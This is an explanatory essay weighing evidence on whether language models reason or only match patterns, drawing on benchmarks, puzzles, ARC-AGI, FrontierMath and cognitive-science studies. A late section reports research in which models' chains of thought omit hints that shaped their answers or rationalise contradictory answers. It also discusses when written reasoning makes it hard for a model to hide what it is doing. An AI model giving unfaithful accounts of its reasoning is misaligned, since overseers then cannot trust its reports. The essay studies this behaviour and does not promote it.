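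The drops from new names and numbers are weak evidence for this. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a difference of several points can easily arise by chance. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* used the study as its example of poor statistical practice. Mirzadeh and colleagues later acknowledged that, under their critics' assumptions, the drops are not statistically significant. They had also pointed out that most models did worse on the new versions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be a little easier than the new versions, every model's score would tend to drop.

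There is some evidence that the original questions were easier than the new versions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight had significant changes in accuracy. The new versions also contained larger numbers, and after allowing for this, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples in the prompt or asked for a short program instead, five of the eight no longer had a significant drop under any of the four new formats. The other models had different weaknesses, so a single conclusion about language models seems premature.

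The drops from irrelevant clauses are far too large to be chance, but they may have another cause. School problems rarely include a number for no reason, so a solver may assume that a strange detail is supposed to matter. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, tested this with GPT-4o and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for the test. These produced almost the same drop. GPT-5.5 then removed every clause that a reasonable reader might think relevant. On the remaining questions, accuracy fell by no more than 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

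GPT-4o was in the original study, so its recovery can't be due to newer training. This supports the explanation that the original clauses were ambiguous. However, the filter kept only 117 of 945 questions, and some of the clauses it removed, such as last month's price, look irrelevant to me. A filter this strict may leave only clauses that nobody would misread. The result is more convincing because a second model kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. I would still count o1-mini's answer as a mistake, because small kiwis are kiwis.

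### Riddles without a trick

The best recent evidence that language models repeat memorized answers comes from riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days, and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no explanation because Monday is three days after Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 such pairs and gave them to nine language models and 100 people.

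| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People usually took the altered riddles literally and got them right. Of the models' mistakes on these riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. When a model had memorised a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. This is strong evidence that stored riddles influenced the answers, because a general weakness at riddles would lower both scores.

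But the experimenters gave the models little chance to reconsider. None of the nine models used a thinking mode, in which a model writes a long chain of thought before answering, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. People had no time limit. The experimenters also excluded people's answers to riddles those people already knew, but kept the models' answers to riddles the models had memorised. That seems fair for measuring how people solve unfamiliar riddles, but it makes the comparison on genuine riddles uneven.

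The models also differed a good deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% right overall and usually took the altered riddles literally, but it still did significantly worse on them than on the originals. The result therefore describes how most of these models answer quickly, and may not apply when the same models think for longer.

Evidence from other trick questions suggests that thinking helps but doesn't solve the problem. *GIM* (2026) includes a river-crossing puzzle with a wolf, a goat, a cabbage and a dove that provides 5 kg of lift when held. The raft can carry the wolf, the cabbage and the dove together, so three crossings are enough instead of the classic puzzle's seven. Four leading models from early 2026, each at its highest thinking level, averaged about 80% of the marks. On *BrainBench* (2026), another set of trick questions, GPT-5.4 with thinking scored 47% on questions about negations and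 exceptions, while the much weaker GPT-4o Mini scored 73%.

### When a drop becomes a collapse

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that accuracy fell to zero for models trained to reason at length, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking and DeepSeek-R1. A fall to zero suggests that a model may have no working method for the problems, whereas a model whose accuracy falls from 85% to 51% still has some way of solving half of them.

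Shojaee and colleagues tested language models on puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 255 for eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, but its accuracy was close to zero with eight or more. Near the point where accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, though they usually had plenty of their 64,000-token budget left. The researchers saw this as a basic limit on how these models reason.

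*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that Herbert Simon solved the Tower of Hanoi with a computer program in 1957. It argues that models that fail at the puzzle are very unlikely to lead to general intelligence, but concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight discs.

Errors build up here as they do in multiplication, so accuracy could collapse even for a model that has learned the method. The table gives the chance of a perfect solution if each move has the same small chance of error and the player never corrects a mistake.

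| Discs | Moves | 99% accurate per move | 99.9% accurate per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% |

A model that is 99% accurate per move seems to collapse at around eight discs, even though its accuracy per move hasn't changed. Shojaee and colleagues were surprised that the models did no better when the prompt contained the correct algorithm, but this is less surprising if the models had already learned the algorithm and failed to carry it out.

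*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the apparent collapse was largely due to limits on output. In one replication, a model working on the Tower of Hanoi wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes another objection, that the required format made models repeat the whole list of moves at each step. If a move takes five tokens, this repetition would take about 41,000 tokens for seven discs. Eight discs would take about 163,000, well over the budget. Writing the list once would stay within the budget for up to 13 discs.

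But the output limit can't explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but made an illegal move before the 50th with 12, too early to have run out of space. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* also reported that models did well when they could write a program to generate the moves instead of listing them. This shows they could state the rule, but programming textbooks often use the Tower of Hanoi as an exercise, so the models may have remembered the program.

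In another puzzle, River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Critics found an error in the experiment. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across, so the models had scored zero on puzzles with no solution. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

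By the formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), River Crossing with three pairs has only 2^7 = 128 possible arrangements of people and boat, many of them against the rules. A simple program could check them all instantly. Yet a model that managed 31 moves in the Tower of Hanoi usually went wrong in River Crossing after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that this is because the web has fewer worked examples of River Crossing. The comparison isn't exact, because the rules of River Crossing are harder to apply at each move, but it is better evidence that models rely on familiar solutions than the collapse itself is.

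### Puzzles meant to be new

Testers can also write new problems and keep them secret to prevent contamination, which happens when test questions or their answers get into the training data. Shojaee and colleagues found signs of contamination in AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. People did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, but the models did worse. One explanation is that some of the older questions were in the models' training data.

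Chollet's ARC-AGI is a test of this kind. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. In 2020 the winner of a public competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that used brute force, in the sense that it searched through combinations of simple grid operations. For several years nothing did much better. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, scored about 5%.

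In December 2024 ARC Prize reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained that version on some of the public puzzles, so the format was familiar, but the test puzzles were not public. By 2026, according to ARC Prize, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% at a cost of $0.52 per puzzle. High scores therefore no longer require an enormous search for each answer.

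ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used puzzles that were harder to solve by trying simple operations. Some required several rules at once. Early reasoning models scored a few percent. Less than a year later, Google reported a verified score of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and must discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. The best model at release scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

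The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that passes the game state to the model, records earlier turns and carries out the model's moves. ARC Prize got 62.7% with its Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and it treats this as the score to compare with others. It got 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the earlier material the model can still draw on. The 37-point difference is therefore not an improvement over time.

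I don't think either score is the true one. A person playing an unfamiliar game might also do much better with a notebook, but the person would still be the one who worked out the rules. If the features only manage what the model can remember, the rules must still have come from the model's own exploration. But 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing models, because 99.9% describes the model together with software built to suit it. ARC Prize has said it isn't claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

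These results are hard to explain on a simple version of the brute-force view, because the test games were supposed to be unlike anything in the training data. A defender can answer that once a test is public, developers can generate many similar games and train on them. The hidden games would then resemble games the models had trained on, as a new face resembled faces FaceNet had trained on. Progress from nearly 0% to over 60% in six months is consistent with this explanation, but also with models having become better at adapting. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, deciding between the two requires knowing how much preparation the models had, which outsiders don't know.

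### Research mathematics

FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, has followed a similar course. The problems in its hardest part, Tier 4, could take specialists weeks. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this version in September. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

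Most of the problems are unpublished, so models can't have found most of the answers on the web. But OpenAI funded the original benchmark and had access to many of its problems, which is a reason for some caution about its models' scores. Because the problems have definite answers that a computer can check, a model may also sometimes succeed by a good guess without a proof. Even so, it is hard to believe that a system could solve nearly all of them by blending the text of similar problems, unless "blending" includes combining mathematical steps in new and correct ways.

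Open problems are a better safeguard against contamination, because a solution that no one has found cannot be in the training data. Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set has 68 problems posed by or associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. AI systems solved two of them on a fixed budget, and reportedly five over all attempts, at a computing cost of more than $220,000. These results contrast sharply with those on Tier 4, but an open problem may be far harder than any problem whose answer a mathematician already knows. A solution that seems new may also turn out to be in an old paper that nobody had connected with the problem.

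On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. These checks are very reliable as long as the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. The other manuscripts are unverified, and OpenAI says they could contain errors. The Next Web reported that a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of objects did not follow the standard procedure. Until mathematicians have examined these papers, they are limited evidence of how much the model can prove.

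### Many tries and a checker

Some of these successes might be due to brute force in the ordinary sense. A system can produce many attempts, search for a long time, and keep only what passes a check. If each attempt has an independent probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a solver is right once in 1,000 tries. With 1,000 tries and a perfect checker, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 5,000 tries, it succeeds over 99% of the time. A solver that fails on almost every try can therefore look very capable if observers see only its successes.

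A correct answer is more impressive when there are more possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right once in 1,000 tries on average. With 1,000 random guesses and a perfect checker, someone who knows no mathematics would have a 63% chance of finding the correct answer.

Suppose the answer is a proof with 100 steps and two options at each step, only one of them right. There are 2^100 candidates, or about 10^30, so 1,000 random guesses would have roughly a one in 10^27 chance of including the right proof. Finding it takes 100 bits of information. Making 1,000 tries with a perfect checker supplies only about 10 bits, so a solver that is right once in 1,000 tries must get the other 90 from what it has learned.

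Real tests often resemble proofs in having far more possible answers than the 1,000 allowed on an AIME problem. A ten-by-ten grid in ten colours can be filled in 10^100 ways, while o3's high-compute run on ARC-AGI-1 used 1,024 samples per puzzle. Sampling can't have found the answers unless the model already concentrated its guesses on a minute fraction of the possible grids. This rules out blind search, but either a large collection of good heuristics or a compact rule could have narrowed the possibilities.

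The checker matters as much as the number of tries. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers, 1,000 tries by the same solver will produce, on average, one right answer and ten wrong ones that pass. Lean is a nearly perfect checker for formal proofs. In ARC-AGI-1 and 2, a solver can check a proposed rule against the example grids, but a wrong rule may fit them all, as the subtraction heuristic fits the table of 49 sums. Essays and business plans have no comparable checker. Systems that rely on search should therefore improve fastest in mathematics and programming, and their success there may be little evidence of how well they reason in other subjects.

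On the Erdős problems, going from a fixed budget to all attempts raised the number solved from two to five, at an overall cost of at least $44,000 per solution. That took a lot of searching, but mathematicians also abandon most of their attempts and publish the ones that work.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Developers also use checkers in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to the right ones. This could teach the model new ways of solving problems, or it could make the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already produce occasionally.

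In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues argued for the second possibility. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up when given many attempts, often hundreds, and sometimes solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made good answers more likely without extending the range of problems the models could solve, and that it could even narrow this range. The conclusion fits what Nagar and Tan found in noughts and crosses, where training greatly improved the moves but hardly changed what the models represented.

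But pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt matches the answer key, so it also counts lucky guesses. On an AIME problem, 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied in 2025 that the original models often reached right answers through wrong reasoning. When they counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks. They reported that it could solve some problems that the original model never solved, however many times they sampled it.

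Shojaee and colleagues found evidence for both views. With equal token budgets, models with and without thinking did about equally well on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems. The thinking models did better on AIME 2024, led by more on AIME 2025, and were clearly better on puzzles of medium difficulty. If older tests are contaminated, the models without thinking may do well on them partly by recall, which would hide the benefit of training. However, one of the two comparisons was between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. That comparison measures the benefit of writing more text and gives little evidence about what reinforcement learning added.

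The distinction between adding an ability and making an answer more likely is also less clear for longer problems. Suppose a problem needs 40 steps, and the original model gets each step right half the time. It will get all 40 right about once in a trillion attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will solve the problem about 67% of the time. The original model could already do every step, so in one sense training has only made existing answers more likely. But no one could have drawn a trillion samples to find the solution, so for anyone using the model, the ability is new.

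## Whether pattern matching rules out reasoning

Someone can accept that a model solves new mathematics problems and still deny that it reasons. The usual argument is that the model only matches patterns, so it doesn't reason. But the conclusion doesn't follow from that claim alone. In full, the argument runs:

1. The model gets its answers by matching patterns from its training data.
2. Reasoning means applying a rule, or a model of the situation, that works the same way whatever the content.
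3. Nothing that gets its answers by matching patterns applies such a rule or model.
4. Therefore the model doesn't reason.

People who use the argument usually state only its first and last lines. The third line is doubtful because the learner that looked up remainders in a stored table both matched patterns and applied the general rule for addition modulo 7.

The second line is the more important missing premise, and it has a long history in cognitive science. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, because thought has a structure that doesn't depend on who fills each role. If all reasoning were like this, a system sensitive to irrelevant content would not be reasoning, but people are sensitive to it too.

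### Parrots and apples

The best-known critics of language models make a slightly different argument. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) The idea came partly from a thought experiment that Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020, in which an octopus listens to telegraph messages between two islands and learns to predict the replies. The octopus could take over one side of the small talk, but if an islander asked how to build a catapult, it would not know what the words refer to.

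This claim is about meaning. It doesn't settle whether the octopus could draw correct conclusions, since a program can prove theorems without understanding the symbols it uses.

Bender still holds that language models manipulate only form, as she told El País in *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026). In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she said that readers imagine a mind behind the text when there is none. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, add that even flawless performance on a task people associate with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. Test scores therefore can't refute or support that position.

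Margaret Mitchell, another author of the 2021 paper, now defends a narrower claim. In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), she writes that people associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that fluent models are intelligent. She calls this "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name". She is right that fluency is poor evidence of intelligence, but that isn't evidence that fluent models lack intelligence. The essay *polly wants a better argument* objects that people use the parrot analogy to dismiss models in general, even those that meet the original critics' own conditions for connecting words to the world. Salvaggio (2026) calls the analogy increasingly contested.

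In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) called ChatGPT "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" and contrasted it with the human mind, which they said looks for explanations. In their example, saying that an apple will fall is a prediction, while saying that it would not have fallen but for the force of gravity is a causal explanation, which they counted as thinking.

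In *chomsky on chatgpt link*, a reader posted this passage and replied that ChatGPT is perfectly capable of causal explanation. It can certainly write a causal explanation, but the web is full of explanations of why apples fall, so writing another is weak evidence of that ability. A better test would change the situation in a way that nobody has described and check whether the model's predictions change as its explanation implies. The network that predicted planetary orbits without recovering Newton's law would have failed this test.

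### What people mean by reasoning

Whether pattern matching excludes reasoning depends on which of at least four things a person means by the word.

Many people use "reasoning" to mean getting right answers to problems that need several steps, which is what most benchmarks measure. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, called such success a sufficiency proof. Fascendini and colleagues recall that Newell and Simon considered it only a first step, because it shows that a system can produce the answer but not how it does so.

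Others use "reasoning" to mean a process whose steps produce the answer. By this definition, a student who copies the answer from the back of the book and then writes out some working has not reasoned, however good the working looks.

Logicians often use "reasoning" to mean sensitivity to logical form alone. If an argument about whales is valid, an argument of the same form about teapots is valid too, and a reasoner should accept both. The missing premise requires this definition.

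Finally, reasoning can mean inference with a stated guarantee. Ordinary logic guarantees that true premises never lead to a false conclusion. Rules learned from data are usually a little wrong, so the guarantee has to be a limit on how often the conclusion is wrong.

A single system can meet some of these definitions and fail others. Take this syllogism:

All mammals are warm-blooded. All whales are mammals. Therefore all whales are warm-blooded.

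A program could check such arguments by picking a typical whale. It would use the second premise to write down "mammal", then the first to get from "mammal" to "warm-blooded". Before answering, it would compare the result with its stored facts about whales and reject it if they conflict.

The program correctly labels the argument valid. Its answer also depends on its intermediate steps, because if someone replaces the word "mammal" with "fish" halfway through, the program can no longer use the first premise and labels the argument invalid. But if the first premise is "All mammals can fly", the conclusion that all whales can fly is false but still follows from the premises. The program rejects it because it has stored the fact that whales don't fly, so it isn't sensitive to form alone. Its answers also carry no guarantee, since nobody has measured how often its stored facts are wrong.

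People behave much like this program. In 1983 Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. People accepted 89% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of those with unbelievable ones. They also accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

This creates a problem for the missing premise. If reasoning requires ignoring content every time, people hardly ever reason. If it only requires being able to ignore content sometimes, a model that sometimes does so can also reason, and evidence that content often affects its answers doesn't show that it can't.

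### Chaining rules with a guarantee

Current language models are furthest from meeting the definition that requires a guarantee. Leslie Valiant, a Harvard computer scientist, created one of the standard theories of when a machine can learn from examples. In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, Valiant (2026) argues that this theory justifies trusting a language model to produce smooth prose, but that nothing comparable justifies trusting the content.

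Most people can say whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine, though nobody taught them the answer. Valiant presumes that they chain together rules they learned separately, for instance about when Aristotle lived and when coffee machines were invented. His system for doing this, Robust Logic, guarantees a limit on the error of the conclusion. If two rules are each wrong in at most 10% of cases, a conclusion that uses both is wrong in at most 20%, because it can be wrong only where at least one of the rules is.

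The guarantee weakens quickly as the chain grows. Five such rules guarantee only 50%, and ten guarantee nothing.

Valiant proposes a way to bring this into language models. Suppose a text says that Bob insulted Joe and that Sue likes Joe. A model might learn the rule that people take revenge on anyone who insults someone they like. With ordinary text, the model has to work out who did what to whom, so Valiant would add tags before training. Bob gets a tag for insulting, Joe gets tags for being insulted and being liked, and Sue gets one for liking. The revenge rule then becomes a check for four tags in the right places. Valiant shows that a machine can learn lists of such checks in a reasonable amount of time if each check involves only a few tags. The model would also output tags, so one step could pass the relationships it had found to the next. Valiant thinks current models lose this information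 between steps.

The proof covers texts in which each relationship occurs only once. If Joan also likes Bill, the tags don't show who likes whom, and the rule would wrongly predict that Joan takes revenge on Bob too. Valiant expects training on real text to prevent this mistake, but he reports no experiments with the method and says experiments are needed.

The guarantee also assumes that the cases stay roughly like those in training. A rule that mammals live on land is right about most mammals, but its overall accuracy is useless to someone who asks only about whales. Valiant writes that reasoning matters most in novel situations, but this assumption is least safe in those situations. Still, Robust Logic shows that a system can learn its rules from data and also reason in a strict sense. Valiant knows of no similar guarantee for the way language models work today, where each step builds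 directly on text.

### Everyday problems that people also get wrong

The missing premise is that people reason with content-independent models and language models don't. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 433 short everyday problems to 46 language models, and each of 142 people answered 55 of the same problems. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the solver must say whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. Chicago is still to the north, because turning around doesn't change Ali's location.

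People got 71% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The table shows eight kinds of problem, with results for people and for Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best matched theirs. The model's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the right option divided by the probability it assigned to the wrong one. A score of 0 means the two options were equally probable, and a negative score means the wrong one was more probable.

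| Kind of problem | People correct | Gemma 4 12B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action changes an object's position | 88% | 12.0 |
| An action leaves an object's state unchanged | 79% | 2.7 |
| In front, behind, left or right of something distant | 75% | 4.5 |
| An action leaves an object's position unchanged | 70% | −1.0 |
| In front, behind, left or right of something nearby | 67% | 1.3 |
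| North, south, east or west of something distant | 64% | −2.5 |
| North, south, east or west of something nearby | 58% | −7.3 |

Problems that were hard for people were generally hard for the model too. Across 11 kinds of problem, each asked in two formats, the correlation between people's accuracy and the model's score was 0.89. Both tended to expect a change where there was none. For example, when soup is on the stove and Ali turns the stove on, people and models correctly say that the soup gets warmer, but they often say the same when the soup is on the table.

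Another set of problems changed only details that shouldn't matter. When coffee was on the table as Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee gets colder. With stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% said the stew does. The correlation with Gemma's scores was lower on this set, at 0.40.

Not all of these answers are failures of reasoning. A reader told about stew and a stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, because people seldom mention a stove for no reason. The irrelevant clauses in school arithmetic problems raised the same difficulty. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their problems are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only which of two answers was more likely. But when an assumption about what people usually do with stew shapes an inference, content is influencing the reasoning, and the models seem to have picked up similar assumptions.

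Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause inside the models. A transformer's attention consists of many units called heads. The researchers replaced each head's activations with those it produced on a slightly different problem. Some of the differences between problems changed the correct answer, as when "north" became "south", while others didn't, as when a painting became a mountain. They called a head abstraction-sensitive if the first kind of swap influenced the model's answer more, and content-sensitive if the second kind did.

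The models had both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads. When the researchers switched off content-sensitive heads in Gemma, its answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The pattern held across the 15 models they analysed, and switching off content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more.

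This is fairly good evidence that content-sensitive processing makes these models resemble people. However, content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, and disturbing an early layer affects every layer after it. The randomly chosen heads came from the whole network, so they don't fully control for this. Random heads from the same layers would have been a better comparison.

Among the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the problems right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, compared with 71% for people, but their answers were less like people's because they avoided many common mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't inspect these models, so they say they can't draw strong conclusions about whether the models use abstract representations of the world. They suspect that better training has taught the models to form abstractions that suit the task, without making their representations more abstract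 in general.

They conclude that people and language models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning, but they don't claim that either lacks abstract models. The conclusion about people rests on behaviour alone, since nobody can switch off parts of a person's brain in the same way. Two systems can also make the same mistakes for different reasons.

People and models also don't always make the same mistakes. On Fascendini and colleagues' riddles, people tended to miss the tricks, while models tended to find tricks that didn't exist. Both results could hold, because everyday problems draw on experience that people have written about at length, whereas famous riddles draw on wording that a model may have memorised and most people haven't.

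### Competence and performance

One reply is that people know more than their mistakes suggest. In the 1960s Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows about the language, from performance, which also depends on memory, attention and fatigue. Someone who loses track halfway through a long sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, a person who says that stew on the table gets warmer may have a good model of stoves but not be using it.

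Studdiford and Lupyan answer that the mistakes are too regular to be lapses. They tested a second group and repeated questions that people had got wrong. People tended to make the same mistakes again, and even wrote justifications for them. (The paper gives the size of this group as 70 in one place and 49 in another.)

But people can make a mistake regularly and still be competent. People who know that two lines are equally long still see one as longer every time they look at a visual illusion. The retest rules out random guessing, but it doesn't show what people would have said after someone pointed out that the stew wasn't on the stove. Studdiford and Lupyan write that people can step back and recognise such mistakes, so they expect that many would see their error.

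People can also be inconsistent in applying rules they know well. Studdiford and Lupyan describe earlier work by Lupyan in which people who could state the rule for even numbers sometimes judged 798 to be odd. Many who correctly called it even still said it was "less even" than 400. Despite these answers, they presumably know what an even number is.

A model's defenders can make the same reply. In 2020 Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should allow for the performance limits of both. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank reported in 2024 that demanding question formats hide the abilities of small language models more than those of large ones. If a person may use pencil and paper to show that they understand multiplication, a model should be allowed to write out its steps.

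The reply needs limits, since an appeal to hidden competence could explain away any failure. It is most convincing when removing a specific obstacle removes the mistake. The obstacle might be a time limit or a misleading phrase for a person, or a cap on output or a prompt that demands an immediate answer for a model. If the mistake remains after every reasonable aid, the person or model probably lacks the competence.

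### When a network has the rule

Conversely, learning the generating rule isn't enough to show that a network reasons. A pocket calculator applies the exact rule for addition, and few people would say that it reasons. Unlike a calculator, the network that adds modulo 113 by trigonometry found its own rule, but it did so during training. Once trained, it only applies the rule. It can't use the rule to work out which of two sums would be larger or to notice that someone else's sum is wrong.

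With language models, it also matters which generating rule people have in mind. People generate the text, and they lie, joke and repeat errors. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. If 60% of the answers in a collection of text are "10 cents", a model that perfectly captured the process behind that text would give that wrong answer 60% of the time, so it would be unreliable on the puzzle even though it modeled people accurately.

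Even so, predicting what people write can require reasoning through what they reasoned through. Ilya Sutskever gives the example of a detective novel whose last page is about to name the murderer. To predict the name well, a model has to infer something from the clues. But it could also do fairly well by using the pattern that the murderer is seldom the first suspect, so success with one novel wouldn't distinguish inference from familiarity with the genre.

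For some subjects, developers have since narrowed the gap between what models learn from text and what is true. They use reinforcement learning with a checker, which rewards a model for giving the correct price of the ball, regardless of what most people write. A model trained this way no longer only imitates human text.

### Whether the written steps are the real ones

A chain of thought seems to let people watch a model reason. Researchers call it faithful if it gives the real reasons for the answer. The answer must depend on the text, and the text must mention anything else that influenced the answer. A chain of thought can meet the first condition without meeting the second.

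In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the second condition. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint were usually longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

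In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found that models can give unfaithful explanations even without planted hints. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Some models repeatedly contradicted themselves by answering yes to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened with 13% of the question pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, so the stronger models were much more faithful on this measure.

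Even when written steps improve answers, they may not work the way they seem to. Also in 2025, Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained small transformers to solve mazes by first writing out a search for the path. They trained others on mazes paired with searches from different mazes. These networks did about as well, and sometimes better, although the steps they wrote had nothing to do with the maze they were solving. The extra tokens may have helped in a way that readers couldn't see.

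Other evidence shows that models do use what they write. In 2026 experiments by Nadgir and colleagues, a model that found an equation from another problem in its own working tended to solve that equation instead. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an explanation for why models rely on their written steps in some cases but not others. They argued that a chain of thought may be a rationalisation if the model can answer without it, but that on harder problems the text has to carry part of the computation, which makes it much harder for the model to hide what it is doing. Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, although this explanation suggests that written steps should be most trustworthy there. The reason may be that a hint lets the model skip the hard part.

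Studdiford and Lupyan found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more on the everyday problems that people often got wrong. This suggests that the model's effort tracks difficulty, but it doesn't show that each step it wrote was necessary.

A convincing chain of thought is weak evidence that the model reasoned in the way described. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers described carrying the 1, but it had actually used a different method. Fascendini and colleagues point out that training data now contain a lot of written reasoning, which makes it harder to tell a model that reasons from one that has memorised what reasoning looks like. The best check is to change a step in the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

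But an unfaithful account doesn't rule out reasoning. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right by a wide margin, said they chose it for its quality, and denied that its position had mattered. People often can't report why they decided something, but we don't conclude from this that they never reason.

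### What each claim would need

Most of the common claims about machine reasoning combine a claim about behaviour with one about its cause. The table separates the two by listing the findings that would support each.

| Claim | Findings that would support it |
|---|---|
| "It's a stochastic parrot", as a claim about how the model works | Its answers follow familiar wording even when the wording points to a wrong answer, and changing its internal record of the situation doesn't change its answers accordingly |
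| "It's a stochastic parrot", as a claim about meaning | An account of what meaning requires, and evidence that the model lacks it. Test scores alone can't supply this |
| "It only matches patterns, so it doesn't reason" | Evidence about how the model gets its answers, and a definition of reasoning that excludes this method but doesn't also exclude most human reasoning |
| "It understands" | Correct answers when the wording or the situation changes, and an internal model of the situation that controls those answers. On Bender's definition, also a connection between its words and the world |
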